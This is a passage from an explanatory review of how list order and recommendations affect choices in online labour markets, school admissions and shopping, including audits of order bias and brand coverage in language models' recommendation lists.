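The most likely reason the results differ is that the freelancers were paying for different things. In the sponsorship experiment, they paid to reach a particular job, so a bid gave some indication of whether they suited it. A monthly membership shows that someone uses the site seriously, but not that they suit a particular job. Listing members first takes up attention that employers might have given to someone more suitable.

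Payment can also reveal who has time for more work. In *Advertising as Coordination* (Filippas, Horton and Urraca, 2023), buyers who saw sellers' advertisements turned to sellers with more spare capacity, and total transactions rose. Paid placement has left total business unchanged in one experiment, slightly reduced it in another and increased it in a third. Its effect on a market seems to depend on what the payment reveals about the person listed first.

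### Suggesting people the employer had not considered

A system can also suggest people who have not applied. *Computer-Mediated Matchmaking* (Horton, 2012) tested this on the freelancing site oDesk, starting in June 2011. The site randomly chose some new employers and, just after they posted a job, showed them about six freelancers with relevant skills, good records and signs of being available. Employers could invite any or none of them to apply.

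*The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* found that recommendations raised the fill rate for technical jobs by 20 per cent. An early version of the paper put the increase at nearly 17 per cent. The fill rate for non-technical jobs did not rise. The recommendations helped most with jobs that would probably have attracted few applicants.

The six suggested freelancers did not take work from people who had applied on their own. For technical jobs, employers also hired more of those applicants, apparently because having some good candidates in the pool led them to screen all of it more carefully.

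The suggestions widened the search because they added names to a pool the employer could still see in full, whereas a shortlist of ten applicants out of three hundred replaces the pool.

Filters also change which applicants employers consider, although the employers set the criteria. Barach's *Filtering the labor pool* reports an experiment in which a large online labour market gave filters to a random group of employers. These employers interviewed only 3.4 per cent fewer applicants per job overall, but 28.9 per cent fewer low-quality applicants and 36.9 per cent fewer high-quality ones, according to a machine-learning estimate of quality that they could not see. More of the interviews must therefore have gone to middling candidates. The filters presumably screened out strong applicants who lacked the usual signs of quality.

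Employers who filter by the same criteria also pursue the same people. Among employers who actively used the filters, offers were 8.9 per cent more likely to be refused and agreed wages were 2.5 per cent higher. Barach treats both figures as suggestive, since employers chose whether to use the filters.

The first chapter of Lu's dissertation covers an experiment in 2016 and 2017 that gave some employers filters for finding freelancers to invite. For web and software jobs, employers with the filters sent about 12 per cent more invitations but filled no more jobs, because they hired invited freelancers instead of people who had applied. They chose freelancers with better reputations, and about 6 per cent fewer of their contracts ended badly. But far fewer freelancers received invitations than sent applications, so the filters probably increased inequality on the site.

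Hiring platforms now use language models to rank candidates. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) reports a live test in which a newly trained model replaced a ranking that combined a language model's separate judgements on each hiring criterion. The share of bad matches shown to employers fell by 27.3 per cent, and the rate at which employers kept the candidates they saw rose by 7.07 per cent. Both changes benefit employers, but these measures cover only the candidates shown, so they cannot detect a loss like the one in Barach's experiment, where employers missed strong candidates they never interviewed.

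### How good advice creates congestion

For people looking for a job or a school place, a good suggestion can become a bad one when many others get it too. Suppose twenty hospitals have five nursing posts each, and a hundred nurses each apply to one hospital. If the nurses spread out evenly, they all get jobs. If an assistant names the same five hospitals to all of them and they apply only there, they compete for 25 posts, so 75 nurses get no job and 75 posts stay empty.

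Much weaker concentration can also do harm. Suppose only twenty nurses follow the assistant and spread evenly over the five hospitals it names, while the other eighty spread evenly over all twenty. Each named hospital gets eight applicants for five posts, and each of the other fifteen gets four. Fifteen nurses get no job and fifteen posts stay empty, even though the effective number of options has fallen only from 20 to about 17.9.

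Real job seekers apply to several places and try again after a rejection, so some of this loss is delay and wasted effort. Congestion can also make forecasts wrong. An assistant might tell each nurse that a particular hospital accepts nearly every qualified applicant, which was true last year, but it will stop being true if enough nurses apply there as a result.

### Recommending high schools in New York

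*Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in New York City, where 13- and 14-year-olds choose from over 900 high-school programmes. Each student submits a ranked list, and a central algorithm assigns the places. The city already tells applicants whether their chance at a programme is high (at least 99 per cent), medium or low (under 1 per cent).

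Using records from the 2024–25 admissions round, the researchers simulated what would happen if the city gave advice to students from middle schools that had sent few people to high-performing programmes. The city would recommend every nearby, high-performing programme where a student had a high chance of admission. When a fifth of the students followed the advice, their chances of getting into the recommended programmes fell steeply. Chances fell most for students in areas with few good programmes, because the system recommended the same ones to all of them.

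The researchers therefore capped how many students could be recommended each programme. They set the caps by running the admissions algorithm on past applications, adding recommended programmes to some students' lists and checking how many still got in. For the real trial, they required that at least 95 per cent of applicants with a high forecast get a place. They then used a second calculation to share out the recommendations, so that as many students as possible got one before anyone got another.

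In the 2025–26 round, the city sent personalised lists to a random group of 444 students and compared them with 822 who got none. Of the students with a list, 16.4 per cent applied to a programme on it, while 10.5 per cent of the comparison group applied to a programme the system would have recommended to them. Among students with a list, 5.6 per cent got a place at such a programme, compared with 3.3 per cent of those without one, but this difference could be due to chance.

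No student with a list was rejected by a recommended programme. This is weak evidence that the caps prevent congestion, since 444 students are a tiny part of a system with about 70,000 applicants. Most of the support for the caps comes from the simulations.

The trial also measures the effect of naming an option at all, which shuffling a list cannot do. About 10% of students would have applied to one of the suggested programmes without the list, and receiving it raised that share by roughly six percentage points. Most students who got a list chose none of its suggestions. They could also consult the full catalogue, their families and their teachers, and they could rank many programmes. The effect might be larger when people use a list as their main source.

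### Congestion in other markets

Other systems have also become congested. Chiang and colleagues cite Neilson (2026), who documents congestion after Chile introduced information and recommendation tools for school choice. They also cite Altmann and colleagues (2026), who gave people online job-search advice on a large scale and found that the gains in employment and earnings shrank as more people received the advice.

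Designers of job recommendations have to weigh what a person wants against what they are likely to get. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) reports two randomised trials. The first compared lists based on both job seekers' preferences and their chances of being hired with lists based on only one of the two. After seeing the results, the researchers gave preferences more influence in the second trial but still aimed mainly to predict hiring. A list built only on the odds of success could limit user agency by steering people away from work they would prefer.

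Neither approach prevents congestion by itself, since many people may want the same job and have a good chance of getting it. *ReCon* (2023) describes a system proposed for LinkedIn that forecasts how many applications each vacancy will get, then lowers the scores of vacancies likely to get too many and raises the scores of those likely to get too few.

On dating platforms, popular users have limited time and interest. According to Chiang and colleagues, Rios and colleagues (2023) raised match rates in two dating markets by changing which profiles people saw over time. Huang and colleagues (2022) improved matching on a dating platform by controlling what users learned about the demand for other users. These interventions show that spreading attention can help people find a match, but they don't isolate the effect of listing order.

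### Showing people where competition is lower

A platform can also reduce crowding without changing its list. In 2019 Facebook ran three experiments on its job board, showing people how many others had applied for a vacancy. Bhole, Fradkin and Horton (2021), in *Information About Vacancy Competition Redirects Job Search*, analysed 29.4 million observations, each covering one job seeker in one experiment. Applications to vacancies with fewer than five applicants rose by 3.8 per cent, while applications to crowded vacancies tended to fall. Total applications rose by 0.59 per cent.

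The researchers found no herding towards vacancies with many applicants, although they had considered that people might take a large number as a sign of a good job. Showing a vacancy's age also helped people to spread out. When Facebook hid the age, job seekers sent 1.8 per cent fewer applications, and those applications were more concentrated.

Very late applicants were more than 65 per cent less likely to get an interview than the first applicant for the same vacancy. This may be partly because stronger candidates apply sooner, but it also suggests that employers look at applications as they arrive and stop before the end. If so, order of arrival works much like position on a list.

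The Facebook experiments had small effects, and the extra line of text took up space on the phone screen, so people saw fewer vacancies. Facebook also randomised individual job seekers rather than whole local markets, so the results show that people redirect their applications, but not how much congestion would fall if everyone had the information.

But more applications do not always cause congestion. *Why Don't Jobseekers Search More?* (Field, Garlick and colleagues, 2023) studied 9,800 people on a job platform in Lahore, Pakistan. Everyone got a monthly text message listing vacancies that matched their education, experience and interests. Half also got a phone call inviting them to start an application, which raised the share of matched vacancies they applied for from 0.2 to 1.5 per cent.

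About 5.9 per cent of the extra applications led to an interview, close to the 6.3 per cent in the comparison group. Other job seekers facing this added competition were no less likely to get interviews, though the researchers had no data on job offers. People had evidently been passing up good vacancies they already knew about, so their main obstacle was starting an application.

Field and colleagues suggest that the extra applications did little harm because many vacancies on such platforms go unfilled. Employers on the freelancing sites also made no hire for about half their jobs. An extra applicant may fill a post that would otherwise stay empty, whereas an extra applicant to a full school can get in only by displacing someone else. An assistant that names the same five employers to everyone therefore does the most harm when those employers already have more good applicants than posts.

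## Laboratory studies of people choosing from ranked lists

In a laboratory study, researchers write the candidate profiles themselves, so they can vary how alike the candidates are, which hiring platforms can rarely do. The drawbacks are that no one is hired and that most of the people choosing are paid participants who may never have recruited anyone.

### Picking from ten or twenty candidates

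For *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues recruited 142 people in Europe through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person chose candidates for ten jobs, ranging from warehouse specialist to paediatric nurse. For each job, they had to shortlist one or three candidates from a list of 10 or 20. The study recorded over 10,000 outcomes, counting candidates the participants passed over as well as those they picked.

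The researchers ordered the lists using ratings from other paid participants, who had judged, without seeing names, employers or universities, how well each profile fitted the job. The shares of selections from the bottom half of the list were much lower than the 50% expected if neither position nor merit had any influence.

| What the researchers varied | Share of selections from the bottom half |
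|---|---|
| Candidates' fitness varied little / widely | 31% / 18% |
| Full profiles on show / details behind a click | 27% / 22% |
| 10 candidates / 20 candidates | 26% / 23% |
| Three to shortlist / one to shortlist | 26% / 23% |
| No mention of AI / told that an AI chose the list | 25% / 24% |

These shares reflect merit as well as position, because someone who chose on merit alone would also pick mostly from the top half. For the five jobs where fitness varied widely, the researchers wrote eight strong profiles, eight weak ones and four in between, so the 18 per cent figure may largely reflect good judgement.

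For the other five jobs, the researchers wrote all twenty profiles to the same standard, so the order reflected only small differences in the ratings. Candidates in the bottom half of the list received 31 per cent of the picks, which made a candidate in the top half about 2.2 times as likely to be picked. The gap between 31 per cent and an even 50 is closer to a true position effect, though merit may still explain part of it. These jobs are the better comparison for an AI shortlist if the system has already removed the weak options.

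Participants saw the same candidates with or without full profiles, so merit cannot explain why full profiles made a difference. Having to click for details seems to have discouraged people more than scrolling did. The researchers had expected full profiles to hurt candidates at the bottom, because people had to scroll further to reach them. An assistant that gives one line per employer and a link to the details may have a similar effect to the lists that required a click.

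List length and shortlist length had small effects. On the measure in the table, either effect could be due to chance, but both were clear when the researchers compared the average rank of the chosen candidates.

The notice that an AI had selected the top 10 or 20 out of 100 applicants made no detectable difference. Participants who didn't see the notice may have assumed that software had sorted the list anyway, so the result doesn't show that trust in AI is unimportant. *The application of AI in digital HRM* reports another experiment, in which people using mock recruitment dashboards paid more attention to applicants an AI system had ranked higher.

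### Equal visibility and unequal selection

Fabris and colleagues also tested whether people select two groups of candidates equally often when both are equally visible. Half the candidates had European names and half had names common in countries such as Morocco, Nigeria and China. The researchers designed the two groups to be equally fit for the jobs.

Each participant saw lists ordered in three ways. One order followed the fitness ratings. Another gave each place an 80 per cent chance of going to the best remaining European candidate, and the third favoured non-European candidates in the same way. The researchers estimated each group's exposure with a model in which attention falls quickly down the list. The fitness order gave both groups about the same exposure, and the two biased orders shifted it by similar amounts in opposite directions.

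They then measured the gap in selections:

gap = (European selection rate − non-European selection rate) / the higher of the two rates

The gap was 22 per cent when the order favoured Europeans and 1 per cent, still in the Europeans' favour, when it favoured non-Europeans. So the top places gave European candidates a clear advantage but brought non-European candidates only about level. The two gaps were 41 and 2 per cent in the experiments where choices followed the order most closely, and 4 per cent and zero where they followed it least.

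The researchers suggest that people read a profile carefully only if it looks promising at first glance, and that a low place and an unfamiliar background both make it look less promising. Even the fitness order, which gave the groups equal exposure, produced a gap of 12 per cent in favour of Europeans. Ranking Europeans higher widened that gap by 10 percentage points, and ranking non-Europeans higher narrowed it by 11. A high place therefore seems to have helped both groups about equally.

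Recent migrants, who had studied and worked abroad, account for that disadvantage. Participants shortlisted 12 per cent of them, compared with 17 per cent of Europeans and 18 per cent of candidates who had a non-European name but a European career. But the researchers had also used less common words to describe the same skills and jobs in the recent migrants' profiles. Raters who couldn't see names or employers scored these profiles 7 per cent lower, so wording probably explains some of the gap.

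Reordering a list may still help despite this result. Fabris and colleagues cite *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020) as earlier evidence that fairer rankings can help minority candidates get selected. They advise checking whom recruiters select as well as who appears near the top.

### What recruiters said

The researchers also had twelve recruiters think aloud while doing a shorter version of the task. Their experience ranged from a few recruitment processes to more than a thousand. Most read from the top down, and two also worked up from the bottom. Some used the first strong candidate as a benchmark and replaced that person if they found someone better.

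Four recruiters said neither the order nor candidates' demographics would affect their choice. Yet when the researchers showed the group the two biased orders, five stressed that people at the top get a closer look, especially when the recruiter is short of time. Most guessed the list followed years of experience or the number of matching skills, but it followed an overall fitness score. A recruiter who makes that mistake may stop early, believing everyone further down has less experience.

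Four recruiters looked for people who already lived near the job, and some doubted whether foreign candidates would know the language or local regulations. These concerns may explain why candidates with foreign careers did worse in the main experiment, but the interviews can't show how much each one mattered. The recruiters had expressed interest in the study through a training programme on algorithmic hiring, so they may have been more alert to bias than most recruiters.

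### The best few or the first few good enough

Recruiters can compare every applicant and take the best, or stop once they have enough suitable people. Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri (2023), in *The Initial Screening Order Problem*, observed both methods over four months with the recruitment staff of a large European company. The staff often had hundreds of applications for a post and aimed to spend a minute on each. They chose the order of the applications from the options in their software, such as sorting by surname.

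Suppose each candidate has a score s between 0 and 1, the recruiter needs k people, and ψ is the lowest acceptable score. The two methods are then:

best-k: read everyone and take the k candidates with the highest s

good-k: read down the list and take the first k candidates with s ≥ ψ

Good-k is the cascade model with several picks instead of one. Order makes no difference under best-k if the recruiter judges everyone consistently, but under good-k, order determines which applications the recruiter reads. Suppose 60 of a hospital's 300 applicants are good enough, scattered at random through the list. A recruiter who needs ten will find them after reading about 50 applications and leave the other 250 unread. The best applicant has only about a one-in-six chance of being among those 50.

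Alvarez and colleagues simulated both methods, mostly with 120 candidates and six places to fill, running each setting 10,000 times. When the pool had many strong candidates, good-k chose people who were almost as good as the best six, but they were seldom the same six people. The employer therefore loses little, while strong candidates miss out because of their position on the list. Raising the minimum score made the two methods produce more similar results, because the recruiter had to read further down the list.

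A better order also reduced the loss. When the order had a correlation of only 0.5 with candidates' quality, good-k came close to best-k, and with a perfect order the two methods chose the same people. This is a good argument for AI ranking, because someone who stops early loses little if the system's ranking roughly matches their own view of quality.

The researchers also simulated recruiters who grow tired and make larger mistakes as they read. In a pool with few strong candidates, a tired recruiter who stopped after finding six who met a minimum score chose better people than one who read everyone, provided that minimum was at least 0.5. But this result depends on how quickly recruiters tire, which the researchers assumed instead of measuring. In one version, the typical error grew by 0.005 with each candidate and reached about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 by the 120th, so the last judgements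 were little better than guesses.

### Order can change the score itself

The Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation that applies psychology to policy and business, found that reviewers became more consistent as they scored more answers. It asked about 150 people online to score real applicants' answers to four work-related questions. Each reviewer rated 100 answers from one to five stars. By the end of the first question, their scores were about 17 per cent closer to the average of all reviewers' scores than at the start. Reviewers may still tire over a longer session.

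The answers to each question appeared in random order, and the first one averaged 3.52 stars, compared with 3.35 for answers overall. That difference is small, but the candidates' scores were so close that it was as large as the gap between the candidates ranked first and twelfth. The twelfth was on the borderline for an interview.

An average answer also scored lower after an outstanding one and higher after a poor one. The effect of a poor answer was larger and extended to the next two or three answers. On a list sorted from best to worst, each option after the first follows a better one, so this contrast could add to the top option's advantage.

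On Expedia and the freelancing site, order mainly affected which options people examined. Here, reviewers read every answer and order still affected their scores, though the effect may be too small for the field experiments to have detected.

*Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* argues that appearing early hurts strong candidates and helps weak ones, because judges avoid extreme marks until they have a sense of the standard. The Behavioural Insights Team recommends presenting candidates to each reviewer in a random order. It had an interest in the result, because it founded Applied, a hiring platform that already worked that way. *Save the last dance for me* points out that a random order gives everyone the same chance of a good place but does not remove these effects.

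### What a rank seems to mean

People also react to the rank number itself. *Ranked lists skew decision-makers' choices toward top option* (2021) describes an experiment by Chun and Larrick in which people chose among six restaurants. One group saw ratings for food, service and overall quality. Another saw the same ratings plus a ranking based on the overall rating, which added no new information. In the first group, 30 per cent chose the restaurant with the highest overall rating, compared with 42 per cent in the second.

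The effect persisted when the researchers labelled the options from #3 to #8, so it did not depend on the top option being labelled #1. People spent more time reading about whichever option ranked highest and overlooked the strengths of the others. An assistant might therefore make people less likely to favour its first suggestion by leaving out the numbers, even if it kept the order.

List length also affects how people interpret a rank. Barnea, Moon and Silverman (2026), in *How rank position and list length shape people's evaluations*, found that people preferred to hire someone ranked 3rd of 12 employees over someone ranked 6th of 24, although both were in the same relative position. They say this is because people judge a rank mainly by its distance from the top.

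Bocconi University's *Second out of 8 or Fourth out of 16?* reports eight experiments, with more than 4,400 people, on the preference for options from shorter lists. In a test with water bottles, people preferred the option from the shorter list even though its relative position was worse. Managers with hiring experience also preferred options from shorter lists, but not when they saw percentiles. The preference weakened when people saw how many alternatives ranked below an option.

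In another set of experiments, people rated *The Godfather*, second on a list of 250 films, more highly when they saw the top 20 than when they saw only the top three, according to Poets&Quants' *Revisiting the Psychology of Rankings* (2024). This result is compatible with the previous finding, though the two seem to conflict. Second place looks better on a longer list, but people don't adjust enough for length to see that 4th of 16 is as good as 2nd of 8.

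This could lead the nurse to see the last of the five employers on her list as a poor option, even if it is one of the best of the sixty the assistant considered. Telling her that the assistant considered sixty may not correct the impression, because the people rating *The Godfather* showed the same effect even though they knew that the full list had 250 films.

### How well participants represent real choosers

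Paid participants may know little about the jobs they are filling and don't have to work with the person they choose, so they may rely on keywords or list order more than a recruiter would. Fabris and colleagues cite evidence that professional recruiters read further down lists than ordinary searchers do, but that order still influences them, particularly under time pressure. The sponsored-application experiment found that employers spending their own money also favoured applicants at the top. Recruiters are therefore likely to favour them too, though perhaps not by the percentages measured in the laboratory.

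The results are a weaker guide to people choosing for themselves. Participants in the hiring tasks learned what to look for from a job description, but the nurse already knows that she needs day shifts and can reject the first employer at once if it doesn't offer them. Clear priorities like hers should weaken the effect of order, though someone still working out what they want may not be protected in this way.

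Some experiments did ask people to choose as customers, though these choices were also small. Coglode's *We better remember the first and last items in a list* summarises a study by Ert and Fleischer (2016) in which 468 people chose from ten hotels, listed in a different order for each group. Hotels at both ends of the list did better, much as papers did in Harris and colleagues' experiment with economists. Barnea and colleagues had people make a real choice between two pens, and most took the one from the shorter list.

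Participants in the shortlisting experiment also had to choose from the list they were given, whereas the nurse can ask for more names, call a friend who works at a hospital, or stay in her present job.

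## Audits of the lists that language models produce

Audits examine lists that chatbots write, whereas in the shortlisting experiments people chose from lists that researchers had written. In an audit, researchers ask a chatbot the same kind of question many times and record which names it gives and in what order.

### How a chatbot makes a list

A chatbot can answer the nurse's request from memory, without consulting a catalogue of hospitals. A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, picking each piece partly at random from the continuations that its training text makes likely. A hospital gets onto the list if its name is a likely continuation of her question. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. At a temperature of zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely piece, so its answers hardly vary.

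A chatbot can also search the web before it answers. It then retrieves pages, assembles a set of candidates from them and selects from that set, as *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) describes for hotel booking. The model has to read the candidates in some order and may be more likely to select the ones it reads first. The person may then favour the ones the model lists first.

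People's choices can partly offset a model's bias towards the option it reads first. Suppose that a model reads about two equally good hospitals and puts the one it read first at the top of its list 65 per cent of the time, and that 60 per cent of people choose the top entry and the rest choose the second. The hospital that the model read first then gets 53 per cent of the choices (0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.4). But if the list has room for only one of the two, that hospital gets the place 65 per cent of the time, and readers can't choose the other from the list.

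### Which brands get onto a list

*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, from September 2026, measured which brands models select when answering from memory. The researchers turned off web search and asked separately for up to five brands of cordless drill, hiking jacket, coffee maker, cat food and boat cruise. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2025, and five models released in 2026: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked each model each question 40 times, producing 1,200 lists. They had first compiled the main competing brands from market data, so they could see which ones were missing from the lists.

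DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi took every place in all 240 lists of drills, so Craftsman and Black+Decker, both large, established brands, never appeared. The cat food lists also contained only five brands, as did the cruise lists, almost without exception. The hiking jacket lists never included L.L.Bean or Eddie Bauer, and the coffee maker lists never included Braun or Philips.

Fame explains these choices poorly. Disney Cruise Line is more widely recognised than Viking, yet Viking ranked high and Disney hardly ever appeared. The best predictor of a brand's prominence in the lists was how often people searched for it on Google, followed by how much they discussed it online. Advertising spending added almost nothing to the prediction once the researchers had accounted for both. These are correlations, so they don't show that more searches would get a brand listed.

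For drills and jackets, the lists leaned towards expensive brands. To see whether stated needs would change that, the researchers wrote 20 detailed requests for each product and put each one to every model twice. Craftsman, which had been on none of the earlier lists, appeared on 35.4 per cent of the new ones, typically around third place. L.L.Bean appeared on only 5.4 per cent, even though one request came from a teacher who wanted a tough, affordable, practical jacket for school trips, which is close to what L.L.Bean sells.

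The researchers then added phrases from the two brands' own marketing. Craftsman appeared in 81.3 per cent of the resulting lists and L.L.Bean in 88.5 per cent. The models had learned enough about both brands to name them, but seldom did so in response to ordinary requests. The researchers chose these two brands because they had never appeared before. Their shares could only rise, and other omitted brands might respond differently.

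The nurse should therefore tell the assistant that she needs day shifts within forty minutes of home, since this can produce employers that a bare request would miss. Even then, a suitable clinic might appear only if she described it in the words it uses about itself, and to do that she would already need to know about it. An assistant that searches the web might find the clinic anyway, but this study could not test that.

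### Favouring AI and favouring the status quo

Some audits look for a type of option that models put forward too often. For *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus asked eleven models that year for ranked lists of five investments, fields of study, careers or start-up ideas. They used 20 questions, each in five wordings, with no web search. An option related to artificial intelligence appeared in 75.18 per cent of the lists, and was usually first. It appeared in nearly every list of fields of study or start-up ideas, in 61 per cent of career lists and in 41 per cent of investment lists. The share for individual models ranged from 57 to 86 per cent.

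The researchers call this prominence rather than bias because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear on such lists. They did find bias in a related test, which checked the models' answers against official American records. When jobs differed only in title, an AI-related title raised the models' salary estimates by 10.2 per cent, but real AI jobs paid only 2.7 per cent more than the matched jobs. The models also overestimated the number of degrees and other credentials that AI programmes award, by about 28 per cent more than for similar computing programmes. A student who asks which courses lead to good pay may therefore get a list based partly on inflated figures.

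Other models have favoured leaving things as they are. University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports an audit of 11 models, published in October 2026, using nearly 55,000 prompts about choices affecting the climate. When the researchers asked whether to go ahead with a plan, the models answered yes 70 per cent of the time if it was already in place and 34 per cent if it was new. Some of that gap may be reasonable, because abandoning an existing plan can be costly.

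The car recommendations are closer to a shortlist. The models recommended electric cars more often to someone in Norway than to someone in Canada, but in both countries at a lower rate than people were already buying them. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that the audit found no clear bias in advice about recipes or home heating.

Models' preferences for AI careers and for the status quo could both arise from repeating what is most common in their training text, even though the two preferences seem to conflict. People write a great deal about AI careers, and they have written about petrol cars for much longer than about the alternatives. The link between brand lists and Google searches is consistent with this explanation, but none of these studies tested it.

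### Asking the same question again

Although the drill lists suggest that models repeat themselves, other evidence suggests that they almost never repeat a whole list. *「ChatGPTのおすすめ毎回違う」けど、出現率ならちゃんと測れるぞ！* (へクス子, 2026) summarises a test in which two marketing companies, SparkToro and Gumshoe, had 600 people put 2,961 queries to three AI systems. The systems returned the same list less than 1 per cent of the time, and the same list in the same order about 0.1 per cent of the time. But one prominent brand appeared in 97 per cent of 71 answers.

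Two lists rarely match exactly, even when a model chooses from few names. If a model drew five names at random from ten, a second list would contain the same five 0.4 per cent of the time. If the five names never changed but their order was random, the same order would recur less than 1 per cent of the time. A low match rate therefore does not show that an assistant offers a wide range of options. Counting how often each name appears over many runs, as the brand study did, is more informative.

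Models vary much less when they choose from a list they are given. Baig and colleagues gave eleven models 108 sets of five hotels, repeating each set five times. Eight of the models picked the same hotel each time a set was repeated. The other three, all small models released in 2024, made their most common choice in 81 to 93 per cent of runs.

People's own answers may vary more than the model's. Nandi (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, asked seven models in October 2026 how much of their savings 800 real households should hold in stocks. The recommended share moved by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points when the same prompt was repeated, and by 24 to 35 points when the household's answer to a question about risk changed. In an American survey, 41 per cent of households gave a different answer to the risk question two years later. In a scripted test, asking one clarifying question reduced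 the change in the recommended share caused by a mistaken answer from 33.5 points to 1.9.

Because an assistant's lists vary, asking again can reveal options that the first list missed. Suppose a suitable hospital appears on 30 per cent of the lists. The nurse has a 30 per cent chance of seeing it if she asks once, and a 66 per cent chance if she asks three times and the answers are independent. Repeating the question won't help if the hospital never appears, as L.L.Bean never did in answer to the plain request.

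### How order affects a model's choice

Five audits gave models options in varied orders and measured how much each position mattered. Baig and colleagues showed twelve models sets of five invented hotels with randomly set prices, guest ratings, review counts and other features. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, used pairs of headphones or coffee machines that matched in price, rating and specifications, and usually added a selling point to one of the pair. *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), from Columbia Business School, asked which of two sets of items, such as countries, was more similar to a third.

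*Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) compared résumés of similar quality for four professions, including nursing. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) had models buy from a mock shopping page that showed eight products in two rows.

| Choice | Models (year of release) | Share for each option if order had no effect | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|
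| One of five hotels | Twelve models (2023 to 2026) | 20% | First place ahead of later places by 2.1 to 3.7 points on average, and by about 26 points in Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) |
| One of two matched products | GPT-4o (2024) | 50% | First option chosen 56.3% of the time, or about 65% when the selling point carried little weight |
| One of two matched products | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 50% | First option chosen about 97% of the time |
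| The more similar of two sets | GPT-3 (2020), GPT-4 (2023), Llama 3.1 (2024) | 50% | First option chosen 63 to 64% of the time |
| The stronger of two résumés | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 8B (all 2024) | 50% | Favoured place, sometimes first and sometimes second, chosen 88 to 94% of the time at a temperature of zero |
| One of eight products | Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 12.5% | 4.5% at the bottom right, but 23 to 27% in the middle of the top row |

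### Why the sizes differ

Much of the difference comes from how closely matched the options were. In the hotel audit, the features varied at random, so one hotel was often clearly better than the rest. A top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of being chosen by 31.6 points and a high price lowered it by 30.0, so order had little effect. In the product audit, when the two products were identical and cost the same, every model chose the first one almost every time.

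A small price difference was often enough to reverse the choice. For models that responded strongly to price, such as GPT-4o, being listed first was worth a price increase of at most 3.2 per cent. In the hotel audit, it was worth about $12 a night, or roughly 6 per cent of the average price. The two audits' results are closer when measured in money than their percentages suggest.

The résumé audit's figures are so high partly because Yin and colleagues chose closely matched résumés. In a preliminary test, they kept sets of three in which each résumé won in at least one order. Clear winners would be more common in a typical pile of applications, though they might not be in a shortlist drawn from it.

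Models also differ a great deal on the same task. Most of the twelve models in the hotel audit were nearly unaffected by order, although the average gap was 2 to 4 points. By a rough calculation, Gemini 2.0 Flash accounts for more than half of that average, and the other eleven have a gap of only one or two points. In the product audit, first place offset a price increase of 14 per cent for GPT-4o mini and more than 80 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, which hardly responded to price.

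The favoured position can also differ between models. On Allouah and colleagues' shopping page, three models released in 2025 all favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the favoured row changed from the bottom to the top. A measurement of one version may therefore not hold for the next.

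In this shopping audit, position mattered more than the prices above suggest. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. Strong position effects remained when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, so the page layout doesn't fully explain this. The listings came from real products, and the prompt told the models only to find something suitable for a typical person, so the models may have had less reason to insist on a low price, but the audits don't settle why the results differ.

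The quality of the candidates can also change which position models favour. In Yin and colleagues' tests, models tended to favour the first résumé when both were strong and the second when both were weak. With three weak résumés, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku sometimes favoured the middle one.

### Breaking ties or passing over better options

An order effect does little harm if the model is only breaking a tie, but more if it makes the model pass over the better option. The two cases are hard to tell apart at a temperature of zero. In an example from Yin and colleagues, one option has a value of 5 to the model, another has a value of 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2. The model always picks the first option because the added 0.2 is larger than the difference in value. Over both orders, each option wins half the time, as if the model were indifferent.

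Adding random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction to the value of the first option reveals a preference that the order had hidden. The better option then wins 37.5 per cent of the time when listed second and 87.5 per cent when listed first, an average of 62.5 per cent.

Yin and colleagues did the same with real models by raising the temperature and repeating each comparison. In one case, a model chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other, although at zero temperature its choice had depended on their order. Order had therefore led the model to reject the applicant it otherwise rated higher. Order also had a stronger effect than gender. In pairs of one man and one woman, GPT-4o mini picked the woman 54.8 per cent of the time and the applicant in the favoured position 92.8 per cent of the time.

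An employer can't find out whether list position influenced a model's choice by asking the model for its reasons. In the hotel audit, models mentioned list position in at most 0.7 per cent of their explanations, although it influenced their choices more than chain membership did. One model mentioned the chain or brand in up to 55 per cent of its explanations, even though chain membership barely affected what the models chose.

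### What reduces the bias

Telling the model to ignore the order does not work well. Allouah and colleagues tried this on the shopping page and the plain list, and the top places kept their advantage. The Columbia researchers also found that telling the model order doesn't matter made no significant difference. When Allouah and colleagues also asked the models to prioritise price, price mattered much more, but some of the position effect remained. A clear statement of needs probably helps because it gives the model a stronger reason to choose something other than the first option.

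Averaging a model's answers over different orders is a better way to reduce its bias toward the first option. When the Columbia researchers combined answers to prompts with varied order, labels and wording, the share going to the first option fell to 50.01 per cent for ChatGPT and 50.06 per cent for Llama. An employer with five finalists can put each person in each place once by running the prompt five times and moving the first name to the end after every run, without trying all 120 possible orders.

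An even split shows only that the bias has cancelled out. Buecheler and colleagues point out that a model that always takes the first option also gives each product half the choices, so averaging its answers doesn't show which product is better. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the comparison at a higher temperature, so that a weak preference can show. They also suggest treating a strong order effect as a warning. If the model changes its answer when the list is reversed, the candidates are probably close and a person should look at them.

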